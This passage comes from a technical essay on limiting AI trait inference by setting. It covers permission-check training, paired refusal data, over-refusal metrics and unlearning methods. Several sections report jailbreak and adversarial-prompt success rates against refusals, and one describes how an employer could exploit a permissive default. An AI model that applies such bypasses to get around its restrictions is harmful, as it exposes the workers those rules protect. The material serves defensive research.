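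For a table of salaries, a company could avoid the problem by having its database withhold the record, as *ACCESS DENIED INC* acknowledges. An inference about depression has no record to withhold. Fazlija and colleagues prove a related limit, using a measure of how much better than chance someone can guess a hidden fact:

advantage = (P − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

Here P is the probability of a correct guess and G is the number of possible answers. If there are four salary bands and someone can guess the right one 70% of the time from a job title alone, the advantage is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.6, even if the assistant refuses every question about salary. Similarly, a manager who is allowed to see that an employee's work is late and that the employee wants to avoid a crowded room can draw conclusions without the assistant's help.

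### Chain-of-Authorization

In *Chain-of-Authorization* (March 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues train a model to write out a permission check before it answers. The system prompt contains labels for what the user may access, and any retrieved documents and tools have their own labels. The model identifies the permissions the request needs, then the permissions the user has, and then checks whether they match. For the personnel assistant, the check might read: "This summary needs permission to assess mental health. The user has permission for leave and scheduling. These do not match."

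If X is the labelled input, T the written check and Y the answer, the model generates them with probability

π(Y, T | X) = π(T | X) · π(Y | X, T)

so the answer depends on a decision that the model has already written. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on examples of users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and members of the public with none. In the last two cases the correct output was a refusal.

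On five datasets, the models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. When given the right permission, they were slightly less accurate than ordinarily fine-tuned models on some tasks and much less accurate on others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8% on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, its score was 62.9% compared with 69.5%, and Mistral 7B's was 57.0% compared with 67.3%.

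The researchers also used jailbreak prompts, false appeals to authority and automated rewording to try to get past the check on the hazardous questions. Users with permission for the wrong subject succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. Those with no permission did no better against the two larger models, but succeeded up to 9.1% of the time against the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

These attacks changed the request but left the labels alone, so they show that the model obeys a true label but don't test whether it can detect a false one. In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted contradictory information into the labels or the written check of Qwen3-1.7B, and refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The answer evidently depends on the check, so an employer who obtained a clinic's label would probably get the answers a clinic gets.

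Using the method for trait inference would also require the model to recognise when a task calls for a forbidden inference. This is harder than recognising a question about chemistry, because a request for a project shortlist can call for an inference about health without mentioning it. The method also trains a model either to answer or to refuse, whereas the personnel assistant should usually do the task and leave the inference out, so the training data would need examples of that.

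### When the model has to guess

Without a reliable label, a provider might let the model infer the setting from the conversation. ChatGPT already estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 and applies extra safeguards if so, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be some 12 million people.

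A model that guesses its setting can also wrongly treat ordinary conversations as restricted, especially when the restricted setting is rare. Suppose a model handles a million conversations, 5% of them in a restricted setting, and recognises both kinds with 95% accuracy. It would correctly identify 47,500 restricted conversations, but it would also misclassify 47,500 ordinary ones as restricted.

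| | Model restricts | Model does not restrict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted setting** | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| **Other settings** | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |

The model misses 2,500 restricted conversations and wrongly restricts 47,500 others, so half of its restrictions apply where the rule allows the inference. Wrong restrictions are this common because the model misjudges both kinds of conversation at the same rate, and there are 19 times as many unrestricted ones. To keep wrong restrictions below a tenth of the total while still catching 95% of restricted conversations, the model would have to misjudge less than about 0.6% of the others.

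The 2,500 misses matter too, because one person may have many conversations. If the errors were independent, the model would have a 64% chance of missing the restriction at least once for an employee with 20 conversations. Real errors are probably correlated, which would spare some employees and expose others repeatedly. The model's guess about its setting is a poor basis for the restriction, but it may still be useful as an extra warning, for example when an account labelled as a clinic starts discussing appraisals.

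### What to do when the signal is missing

A builder also has to decide what the system does when it has no signal or when signals conflict. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that ChatGPT defaults to the more restrictive under-18 experience if the company is not confident about someone's age, and that adults can verify theirs. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* notes that adults whom the system misjudges may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video, and so give up more personal information to correct the error.

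The best default for conversations without a signal depends on how likely the restricted setting is and how bad each mistake would be. If 5% of these conversations are in the restricted setting, restricting all of them makes sense only if a missed restriction does more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary one. That seems to favour a permissive default, but the 5% may be misleading because a clinic that needs the inference has a reason to identify itself, while an employer that wants a forbidden inference has a reason not to. Under a permissive default, the employer could get the inference by leaving the field blank.

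A restrictive default is therefore better for business customers, and the clinic can prove its status once, when it signs up. If the metadata and the system prompt conflict, the system should apply the stricter rule and alert an administrator. People with personal accounts often ask about their own mood and should not need a certificate to do so. The default for those accounts could let the model help users reflect on their own mood but restrict it from assessing other people.

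A restrictive default can also be dangerous. If a software update drops the clinic's metadata, the intake assistant might keep producing fluent summaries that no longer mention possible depression, and a nurse could conclude that the patient showed no signs of it. The clinic's software should show an error when the metadata is missing. Emergency help for someone who mentions suicide should not depend on the metadata.

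### When settings overlap

Some conversations belong to two settings at once. Emotion recognition in a hospital or a football stadium may capture staff as well as patients or spectators. The European Commission accepts that deployers cannot avoid this completely and treats such systems as outside the workplace ban if staff are not their main target. Deployers must still use safeguards against screening employees and ensure the system does not adversely affect them.

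An occupational health service, whose doctors and nurses look after an employer's workers, is a harder case because the employee is the intended subject of the model's inferences. If she tells the service's assistant about her sleep, the nurse has good reason to see "possible depression", but her manager does not. If the setting has a single label, "workplace" would hide the inference from the nurse, while "clinic" might show it to the manager.

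Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests what limits to set. The ICO's *What if we use occupational health schemes?* tells employers not to compromise the confidentiality of communications between workers and occupational health professionals. Its *When can we share workers' health information?* adds that other workers should not normally receive health information unless they genuinely need it for their jobs.

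The signal should therefore include the recipient and purpose of each output. The service could run its assistant on a separate endpoint, with logs the employer cannot open, and apply the clinic's rule to notes for the nurse. The workplace rule would apply to a report to the manager, which would contain only what the nurse had approved, such as a recommendation for later starting times. The assistant drafting the report should receive that recommendation but not the original conversation, so that it has no symptoms from which to infer the diagnosis.

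Using voice would complicate this arrangement in the EU. The European Commission says the ban does not cover a medical practitioner's use of emotion recognition during an examination, but does cover systems intended to detect depression at work. An occupational health examination fits both descriptions, so the service would be safer using only text until an authority or court settles the question.

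## Training the model to refuse in one setting and answer in another

A setting signal only helps if the model responds to it. Refusal training can teach it to do so. In this method, the provider trains the model further on examples of declining certain requests. Providers mostly use it for requests the model should refuse in every setting, but here the model has to learn to answer "Does she seem depressed?" in a clinic and refuse when an employer is using it.

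### Building the pairs

The provider takes one request, puts it under each setting signal, and writes the reply it wants in each case. For the employee's message about waking at four, the training examples might look like this:

| Setting signal | Request | Reply to train on |
|---|---|---|
| **Workplace** | Does she seem depressed? | A short refusal and an offer to help with the scheduling |
| **Clinic** | Does she seem depressed? | Possibly, with the sentences that suggest it |
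| **Workplace** | Summarise this message. | The late figures and the request for cover |
| **Clinic** | Summarise this message. | The same facts, plus possible depression |
| **Workplace** | I have depression. Please say so in my leave request. | The leave request, with the condition in it |

The first four rows make two pairs. In the second pair, the workplace reply does the task but leaves out the inference. A provider that trained only on direct questions would miss this case, although a manager is probably more likely to ask for a summary than for a diagnosis. In the last row, the employee has stated her condition, so the model has nothing to infer and a refusal would be a mistake.

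The two examples in a pair should differ only in the signal. If all the workplace examples were emails and all the clinic examples were spoken complaints, the model could learn to distinguish emails from spoken complaints instead of using the signal. It would then refuse a patient who pasted in an email.

The training examples should also vary the signal. Some should omit it and have the stricter reply as the target. In others, the signal should indicate a workplace while an employee types "this is a clinic", and the target should still be the workplace reply.

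*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) uses a similar design for images. Its dataset gives each harmless picture one acceptable instruction and one unacceptable one, so a model can't decide from the picture alone whether to refuse. With setting pairs, the model can't decide from the instruction either.

### The loss

Training adjusts the weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For paired data, the loss can have three terms:

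L = E[−log p(a | c, x)] + λ · E[−log p(r | w, x)] + β · E[KL(p(· | z), p₀(· | z))]

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, p₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to the same text, and E is the average over the examples.

The first term covers the allowed half of each pair. Here x is the request, c is the clinic's signal, and a is the answer the provider wants in that setting. The term falls as the model assigns that answer a higher probability, from about 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 to about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

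The second term does the same for the restricted half, using the workplace signal w and the refusal or trimmed reply r. The weight λ sets how much a missed refusal counts relative to a missing answer.

The third term penalises drift. Its prompts, z, come from outside the pairs and cover tasks such as drafting letters, explaining a payslip and comforting someone after a bad day. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two models agree. The weight β controls the strength of the penalty. If β is too low, the model may get worse at unrelated work, as happened with the access-control adapter in the previous section, and if it is too high, the model barely learns the restriction. The prompts in z must also exclude the workplace requests that the rule forbids, or the third term will push the model back towards answering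 them.

The parts of this loss are well known. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) use the first two terms, with λ set to 1, to train models that answer some kinds of task and reject the rest. They also try direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another and penalises it for moving away from the original model. No published study seems to have tested all three terms together on trait inference, so the evidence below comes from related problems.

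### What goes wrong without pairs

A short calculation shows why the allowed half matters. Suppose a model ignores the signal and refuses with probability q in both settings. Ignoring the exact wording of the replies, its loss on a pair is

−log(1 − q) − λ · log q

which is smallest when q = λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the best such a model can do is refuse half the time, at a cost of about 1.4 per pair. A model that uses the signal can bring the cost close to zero, so training rewards it for doing so.

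Without the clinic's examples, the only term left is −λ · log q, which is smallest when q = 1, meaning the model always refuses. Training then doesn't push the model to learn the signal, because refusing the topic everywhere makes this term just as small.

Something like this happened when Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned the open model Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals. The refusals covered several kinds of request, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones. The researchers tested versions of the model on 379 harmless questions that resembled the ones it should refuse. The version trained only on the conversations refused 1.3% of them, while the version trained with the refusals added refused 31.8%. When the researchers also added about 1,000 harmless lookalikes with proper answers, the refusal rate fell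 to 18.2%.

That experiment used ten refusals for each lookalike, so Jain and colleagues ran another with equal numbers. They taught a model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know. Training on just 200 such refusals also made it refuse more trivia questions and more requests of other kinds. Adding one answerable question about an older event for each refusal limited this effect.

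The wording of these lookalikes helps the model distinguish them from the forbidden questions. In a setting pair, the wording is identical and the only difference may be one line in a long system prompt, so a provider will probably need at least as many allowed examples as restricted ones.

### OpenAI's rule for voices and pictures

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early attempt to train a general-purpose model to treat some trait inferences differently from others. GPT-4o could process speech directly, without a transcript. OpenAI trained it to refuse to infer traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion, personality, politics, race or sexual preference. The company called these "ungrounded inferences". It trained the model to answer questions about traits that can be audible, such as accent and nationality, but with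 some hedging, for example by saying that a speaker sounds British. An early version responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%.

Neither list of examples mentions emotion or health, although OpenAI had outside testers examine how the model perceived emotion. OpenAI also applied the same rule to every customer. It sorted inferences by whether the audio could support them. This is a sensible way to prevent baseless guesses, but it doesn't help much with a workplace restriction, because the EU's ban covers inferring a call-centre agent's anger even when the voice makes it obvious.

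The 84% figure also combines two kinds of mistake the model might have made, such as guessing at someone's religion or refusing to describe an accent. OpenAI did report the two separately for a related task, recognising speakers by voice. The model correctly refused to name a speaker 98% of the time, up from 83% in the early version. When it should have answered, as with a famous quotation, it did so 83% of the time, up from 70%.

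The refusals were not hard to get around. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025), simple changes to the prompt were enough, and GPT-4o then inferred sensitive traits with non-trivial accuracy. (The later section "Testing whether the capability is still there" deals with what refusal training leaves in the model.)

Later system cards have reported on pictures. In its card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) tested ungrounded questions such as which person in an image is more dangerous, or what job a woman has. The second column covers prompts designed to get past the refusal:

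| Model | Refused ordinary requests | Refused adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 99% | 92% |
| **o4-mini** | 95% | 81% |
| **o1** (earlier model) | 95% | 82% |

The same card includes over-refusal scores, but they come from a general test of harmless requests. They don't show how often the models refused reasonable questions about people in pictures.

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to a setting-dependent restriction. The developer's message tells the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, which the same model would give freely elsewhere, and a user then tries to trick it into doing so. o3 and o1 withheld the answer 99% of the time and o4-mini 93%. When the instruction was in the higher-ranking system message, o4-mini withheld it only 69% of the time, which is odd because that message is supposed to carry more weight. The test also doesn't check whether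 the model helps the user, so a tutor that refused to help at all would pass.

The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current voice models, lists the identification of sensitive traits among the topics that testers explored, but its account of the testing gives no separate result for it. The company says the early findings led it to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

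### Traits that slip out in descriptions

A model can refuse every direct question about a trait and still mention the trait when someone asks for something else. Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-LLaVA*, built the PRISM benchmark to measure both. It has 2,200 images and covers five traits: age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. Some prompts ask about a trait directly, and a tougher version adds "Don't refuse to answer." Other prompts are open-ended, such as a request to describe everyone in detail.

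The supplement to *Safe-LLaVA* gives results for two commercial models, both now old. The last two rows of the table compare an open model, LLaVA-v1.5 7B, with a version the researchers trained to protect these traits.

| Model | Refused direct questions | Refused the tougher version | Descriptions naming none of the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 36.2% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 2.4% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
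| **LLaVA-v1.5 7B** | 9.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| **Safe-LLaVA 7B** | 98.5% | 96.3% | 91.6% |

GPT-4o refused every direct question about the traits but named at least one of them in almost two-thirds of its descriptions, which a test using only direct questions would have missed.

The descriptions mentioned gender and age most often. Among the off-the-shelf open models, 29% to 93% of descriptions mentioned gender and 26% to 81% mentioned age. Race appeared in under 5% for every model except Gemma 4B, where it appeared in 27%. Many of these "leaks" are just the word "woman" in a caption, which few people would mind, and PRISM doesn't cover emotion or illness. But a summary of an employee's message is also an open-ended description, so the personnel assistant could reveal in a summary what it would refuse to infer if asked directly.

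*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about why a model can refuse direct questions about people's traits yet still mention those traits unprompted. In three open vision models, it compared the activations for replies that mentioned a trait with those for replies that didn't, and separately compared refusals with direct answers. Each comparison gave a direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly at right angles in all three models. Pushing a model towards refusal would therefore do little to stop the unprompted mentions, so the training pairs need to include summaries and descriptions as well as questions.

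Kim and colleagues did this by editing LLaVA's training data. They used GPT-4o to replace answers to direct questions about traits with refusals. Where an answer mentioned a trait unprompted, they had GPT-4o substitute a neutral term, so that "a young Asian man" became "a person". They then trained the model on the edited data. On four general benchmarks, excluding questions about people, the new model scored about as well as the old one, with changes between −0.7 and +3.1 points.

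A manual check of 500 examples found errors in the cleaning. GPT-4o had properly fixed 132 of the 146 examples that contained a protected trait, but it had also flagged 28 of the 354 that didn't. Wrongly flagged examples can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. The benchmarks wouldn't detect this because they have no people in them, so they don't measure how often the model refuses harmless questions about a person.

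Safe-LLaVA applies its restriction everywhere. A doctor who asked it to assess a patient's weight from a photograph would get the same refusal as a recruiter. To make the restriction depend on the setting, the researchers would have had to keep the original answers, attach a clinical signal to them, and train on both versions.

A simpler approach is to tell the model what not to reveal. Kim and colleagues tried this on 250 examples with four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma. Even then, the models refused at most 8.5% of direct questions, according to one automated judge.

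### Prompts, fine-tuning and other methods

Yunis and colleagues make a wider comparison. Their aim is to limit a model to its job, so that a shopping assistant doesn't write code. They sorted tasks such as summarising, continuing a story and solving maths problems into ones the model should accept and ones it should reject. They then tried six methods:

- a system prompt that tells the model to refuse everything outside its job
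- supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on correct answers and a fixed refusal
- DPO
- a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and decides whether to let the request through
- Circuit Breakers, which trains the model so that rejected requests produce very different activations from before, while accepted requests produce nearly the same ones
- fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers

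The table gives results for Mistral 7B when its job covered six kinds of language task. The last column covers kinds of request found in neither the accepted nor the rejected training data.

| Method | Accepted tasks wrongly refused | Familiar rejects refused | Unfamiliar rejects refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| **Fine-tuning** | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| **DPO** | 1% | 100% | 54% |
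| **Probe** | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| **Circuit Breakers** | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| **Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers** | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Fine-tuning almost never refused a task it should have accepted, and it did those tasks best. But it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar requests it should have refused, fewer than the system prompt did. The probe caught nearly all of them but wrongly refused about a fifth of the tasks it should have accepted. Results varied a lot between tasks. When the accepted tasks were maths and programming instead, the probe wrongly refused only 4% of them, while the combined method wrongly refused 26%.

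How well fine-tuning works depends largely on the examples. When Yunis and colleagues trained on only a few kinds of rejected task, Circuit Breakers did better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved as they added more kinds and eventually did better than Circuit Breakers. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so the variety of examples seems to matter more than the number. For the personnel assistant, a provider would do better to collect many kinds of request (summaries, shortlists, rota planning, "is she up to it?") than to write thousands of versions of one question.

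Circuit Breakers was the most resistant to prompts designed to defeat the restriction. The researchers link this to its altering the activations for the whole prompt, whereas fine-tuning and DPO mostly alter those near the end. However, small changes in the number of training steps could change its results greatly, and the best layers to modify differed between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe.

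A probe also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the serving system can run it on workplace requests and skip it for clinic requests, and the model doesn't need to learn the signal. But this kind of probe accepts or rejects a whole request. It can block a manager's question about whether someone is depressed, but it can't remove any mention of depression from a summary the manager is entitled to have. Limiting the model to its job has the same drawback, because summarising messages is part of the job. For these requests, the provider needs the trimmed replies in the paired data.

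### When the writer triggers the refusal

In the approaches described so far, the provider and the deployer make all the decisions, and the employee has to trust them. TRACE-RPS, a method from Yan and colleagues, gives the writer of a text some control by changing the text before they share it. One part of the method rewrites the phrases that reveal the most, and the other adds a short string that makes a model refuse to infer anything about the writer.

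On open models, the combination cut the accuracy of guesses about traits such as age, income and location from about 50% to below 5%. That drop slightly overstates the protection, because an attacker can still guess at random after each refusal. Yan and colleagues estimate that such an attacker would be right 13% to 16% of the time.

The added string requires access to the model's word probabilities, which Yan and colleagues had only for open models. For closed models, the writer can only rewrite the text. Rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from about 71% to 27% on one set of invented profiles and 34% on another, so the model still inferred a good deal.

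This protection also stays with the text in every setting. If the employee sent the same protected message to her doctor, the clinic's assistant might refuse to assess her as well. One open model, Qwen2.5 7B, tended to guess even after starting to refuse, so the researchers steered it towards wrong answers instead. Wrong answers may be a reasonable defence against a stranger profiling people online, but they would be dangerous in a clinic. The method suits posts that the author wants nobody to analyse, and it cannot allow an inference in one setting while blocking it in others.

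### Measuring over-refusal and missed refusals

A model can fail to follow a restriction by making an inference that the rule forbids (a missed refusal) or by declining a request that the rule allows (an over-refusal). Testers should report the two rates separately for each trait and setting. An overall accuracy of 84% on equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests could mean that the model refused every forbidden request but answered only 68% of the allowed ones, or the reverse. An employer might accept the first model, but a clinic would not accept one that declines so many allowed requests.

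A small improvement in refusing harmful requests can hide a large drop in answering harmless ones. OpenAI described GPT-4o and o3 as performing at parity on declining to create harmful images. The share of safe outcomes rose from 96% with GPT-4o to 98% with o3, but the share of harmless requests that the system accepted fell from 86% to 55%.

Summary scores can hide over-refusal too. Jain and colleagues use the F1 score, a common measure that in this case equals

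F1 = 2C / (2C + M + O)

where C is the number of correct refusals, M the number of missed refusals and O the number of over-refusals. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. When the researchers added the harmless lookalikes to their training data, wrong refusals fell from 31.8% to 18.2%, but F1 rose only from 0.900 to 0.918. One reason is that the test had 1,000 requests to refuse and just 379 to answer.

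For a setting-dependent restriction, the pairs offer a better measure. The tester counts a pair as passed only if the model withholds the inference in the workplace and gives it in the clinic. A model that ignores the signal and refuses with probability q passes a share q(1 − q) of the pairs, which can't exceed 25%, though it gets half of the individual requests right. The test pairs should use wordings that were not in the training data. (How many pairs a tester needs is a matter for "Verifying the restriction as a whole".)

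Testers also have to agree on what counts as a refusal. In the experiment where Kim and colleagues told models not to reveal traits, Qwen2.5-VL refused 8.5% of direct questions according to one automated judge and 26.5% according to another. For questions about body weight, the two figures were 29% and 92%. Hedged replies may explain some of the difference. Another model, InternVL 3, often replied that a trait was difficult to determine, which expresses doubt but isn't really a refusal. The grading instructions should state that a reply like "It's hard to say, but she may be depressed" breaks the rule in the workplace.

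Once the provider knows both rates, it can try to adjust the balance between them. Jain and colleagues trained their model to begin each refusal with a special marker. The probability that the model assigns to the marker serves as a score, and whoever runs the model can choose how high it must be before the model refuses. With a separate marker for each reason to refuse, they made the model stricter about two kinds of request. Correct refusals rose from about 85% to 90% for one and 94% for the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. When they used a single marker for all refusals and made the model stricter, wrong refusals reached 22.8%. A provider could give health inferences about workers their own marker and make the model stricter about them without affecting other refusals.

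Counting refusals won't show when a clinic's assistant leaves possible depression out of its summaries, a danger described in the previous section. To find such omissions, the tester needs patient messages that clinicians agree the assistant should flag, and should count how many it flags before and after the training.

Comparing the restricted model with the original matters because the original may already have had the same weakness. According to *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), current voice systems often behave as if they had only a transcript of the speech, and telling them to pay attention to delivery helps only partly and inconsistently. If a clinic's voice assistant misses a patient's flat, exhausted tone, the restriction may not be the cause.

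## Unlearning: removing the capability from the weights

A model that declines in the workplace and answers in the clinic still has the capability in its weights, and someone who finds the right prompt may be able to use it. Unlearning, which is more ambitious than refusal training, changes a trained model's weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge or capabilities. If it worked for trait inference, the personnel assistant would be unable to tell that an employee might be depressed, whatever a manager typed.

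### Forgetting some examples and keeping others

The provider needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose effect it wants to remove, and the retain set holds examples of what the model should still do well. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, write the usual objective as

L = −λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r

Here L_f is the model's loss on the forget set, L_r is its loss on the retain set, and the two λs set how much each counts. Training minimizes L, which pushes L_f up, because its term has a minus sign, and keeps L_r low.

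Used alone, the first term can damage the rest of the model. If the model gives probability p to an answer it is meant to forget, the loss on that answer is −log p. Training to raise this loss is called gradient ascent, and it has no natural stopping point because the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, used it to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from Zephyr 7B, an open model. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 27.0%, barely better than guessing. When they asked it which pigment makes plants green, it produced little but punctuation.

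### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

A gentler method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a random direction u at the start and keep it fixed. On text from the forget set, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a very large vector in that direction. On text from the retain set, it keeps them close to those of the original model:

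L = E_forget[‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

In this formula, t is a token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The activations for that token are h(t) in the model being trained and h₀(t) in the original model. The constant c sets the size of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Training changes the weights of only three layers. Experiments by Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such large activations, and the model often writes gibberish when the unlearned subject comes up.

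*The WMDP Benchmark* introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure the effect of unlearning. The published version has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge that borders on the dangerous kind, so that publishing them doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Guessing would score 25%.

For biology, the forget set was a collection of research papers and the retain set came from Wikipedia. RMU, applied to both biology and cybersecurity, cut Zephyr's WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi 34B's biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and its MMLU score fell by two points.

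The unlearning was not very precise, because Zephyr also lost introductory virology and ordinary computer security. But simple probes trained on the activations did only slightly better than guessing. An early version of the method was also tested, on just two questions, against an automated search for prompts that would recover the knowledge. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the altered model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

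### Trait inference has no list of facts

Research on unlearning "personal attributes" usually concerns stored facts. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for such methods, includes questions about a named person's age or email address. A provider can list those facts in a forget set. Trait inference also works on people who don't appear in the model's training data, which is why Staab and colleagues separated it from the recall of memorised data.

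*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives examples of remarks that a model can use to infer things about a writer. One about vending machines built into apartment walls points to Tokyo, and one about missed anniversaries and shared calendars suggests that the writer is in a relationship. A provider could never list all such remarks, and nobody would want to remove a model's ordinary knowledge of vending machines and anniversaries. Often no single remark is decisive, but a model can add up weak signals from across a text. The attack in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) draws on meaning, context and style.

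Depression has a fairly definite set of signs, such as broken sleep, withdrawal and poor concentration, and a provider could try to remove the model's knowledge of them. The model would then be unable to explain depression to an employee who asked about it, and it might still detect from the way someone wrote that she was doing badly.

There is a worse problem with the employee's message about waking at four. A model can afford to produce gibberish about enhancing a virus, but the personnel assistant has to read this message to report the late figures and the request for cover. If the provider puts the message in RMU's forget set, training scrambles all of it, including the figures. If the message goes in both sets, the two terms pull the same activations in different directions. With both terms applied to one token, the loss is smallest at

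h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α)

which is a partly scrambled version of the original. The manager's request can't settle the conflict if it comes after the message. These models process text from left to right, so the activations for the message are the same whether the manager then asks for a summary or a diagnosis.

To follow its rule, the personnel assistant also needs some of the capability, both to choose a suitable tone and to judge the danger when an employee mentions suicide.

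Good results on WMDP may not carry over to emotion or health. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the benchmark as testing whether a model forgets factual knowledge in particular domains. Few everyday tasks depend on that knowledge, whereas evidence of emotion appears throughout ordinary language. Koch and colleagues' predictions barely got worse when they masked the explicit emotion words in people's speech.

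Li, Pan and colleagues also found that RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because the model relearned the forgotten material from similar text. A personnel assistant needs the two sets to be similar, because the requests it most needs to keep handling well, such as a request for bereavement leave or a furious complaint, are the ones that most resemble the forget set.

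There seems to be no published study that unlearns trait inference itself in a general-purpose model. The closest in subject is *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025), which studied systems that recognise emotion and detect depression from speech, but the goal was for the systems to keep doing this well after unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) calls unlearning in speech a "nascent field", and the earlier work it describes concerns phrases, keywords and speakers.

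*Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) is less closely related, but it includes emotion-recognition models trained not to encode a speaker's gender. That is an easier task, because such a model only has to recognize emotion and can do so without encoding gender.

### Damage to nearby requests

Two recent methods try to make unlearning more precise. Ling and colleagues found that after RMU, a model can do well on ordinary questions but still fail on a harmless one when the prompt also mentions the forgotten subject. When they asked an RMU-trained Zephyr a question about plant pigment, it answered "chlorophyll". When they first added a note saying that the question came from a biosecurity review, the answer began "This is a saaaa".

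Their method, RA², collects 5,000 sample activations from the retain set and pulls the activations for forget-set text towards the nearest few samples, instead of in a random direction. Later layers then receive activations close to those that ordinary text produces. The last column of the table shows MMLU scores when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question.

| Zephyr 7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
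|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| **RMU** | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| **RA²** | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

RMU and RA² have nearly the same scores in the first two columns. In the third, RMU falls almost to chance, while RA² keeps about three-quarters of the original score. With another open model, Qwen3 8B, RA² keeps about 69%.

Losing a quarter of the score might be acceptable for a biology model, because few people ask about bioweapons and then about algebra. In a personnel assistant, harmless requests appear alongside signs of distress all the time, often in the same sentence. Still, the idea behind RA² suits trait inference better than RMU does, because an employer would be content if the model treated a message that mentions sleeplessness much like any other message about late work. Nobody has tested whether RA² can do this while preserving the facts in the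 message.

The other method is LOCUS, which Das and Roy (2026) describe in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, then swap activations between the two, one component at a time, to see which components affect the hazardous answer. Within those components, they find the directions in which the paired activations differ and remove them, except for whatever overlaps with general abilities. Finally, they fine-tune about 1% of the weights in those components, avoiding changes that would harm performance on ordinary text.

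They made three versions of Qwen3 8B, each with one subject removed:

| Qwen3 8B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 64.8% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| **Biology removed** | 37.8% | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| **Cybersecurity removed** | 64.1% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| **Chemistry removed** | 64.3% | 61.0% | 38.9% |

Each version lost more than 20 points on its own subject and less than one point on the others. This selectivity is impressive, but scores near 38% are well above guessing, so the tests still detected a fair amount of knowledge.

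Das and Roy also measured how far the directions for different abilities overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The directions for the three hazardous subjects overlapped with each other by 0.08 to 0.10, but with those for general abilities by 0.19 to 0.32. The overlap between reading emotion and general abilities is probably larger still, but no one seems to have measured it. A researcher could adapt the paired questions to do so, giving a model two versions of an employee's message, one with the remark about sleep and one without, and comparing the resulting directions with those the model uses for tactful replies.

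The test of general abilities would also have to change. LOCUS kept about 96% of Qwen3's performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language modelling, but those tests don't measure whether the model can still comfort someone.

### One set of weights for every setting

Even perfectly selective unlearning would remove the capability for everyone who uses the altered model, so the clinic's intake assistant could no longer flag possible depression if it ran on that model.

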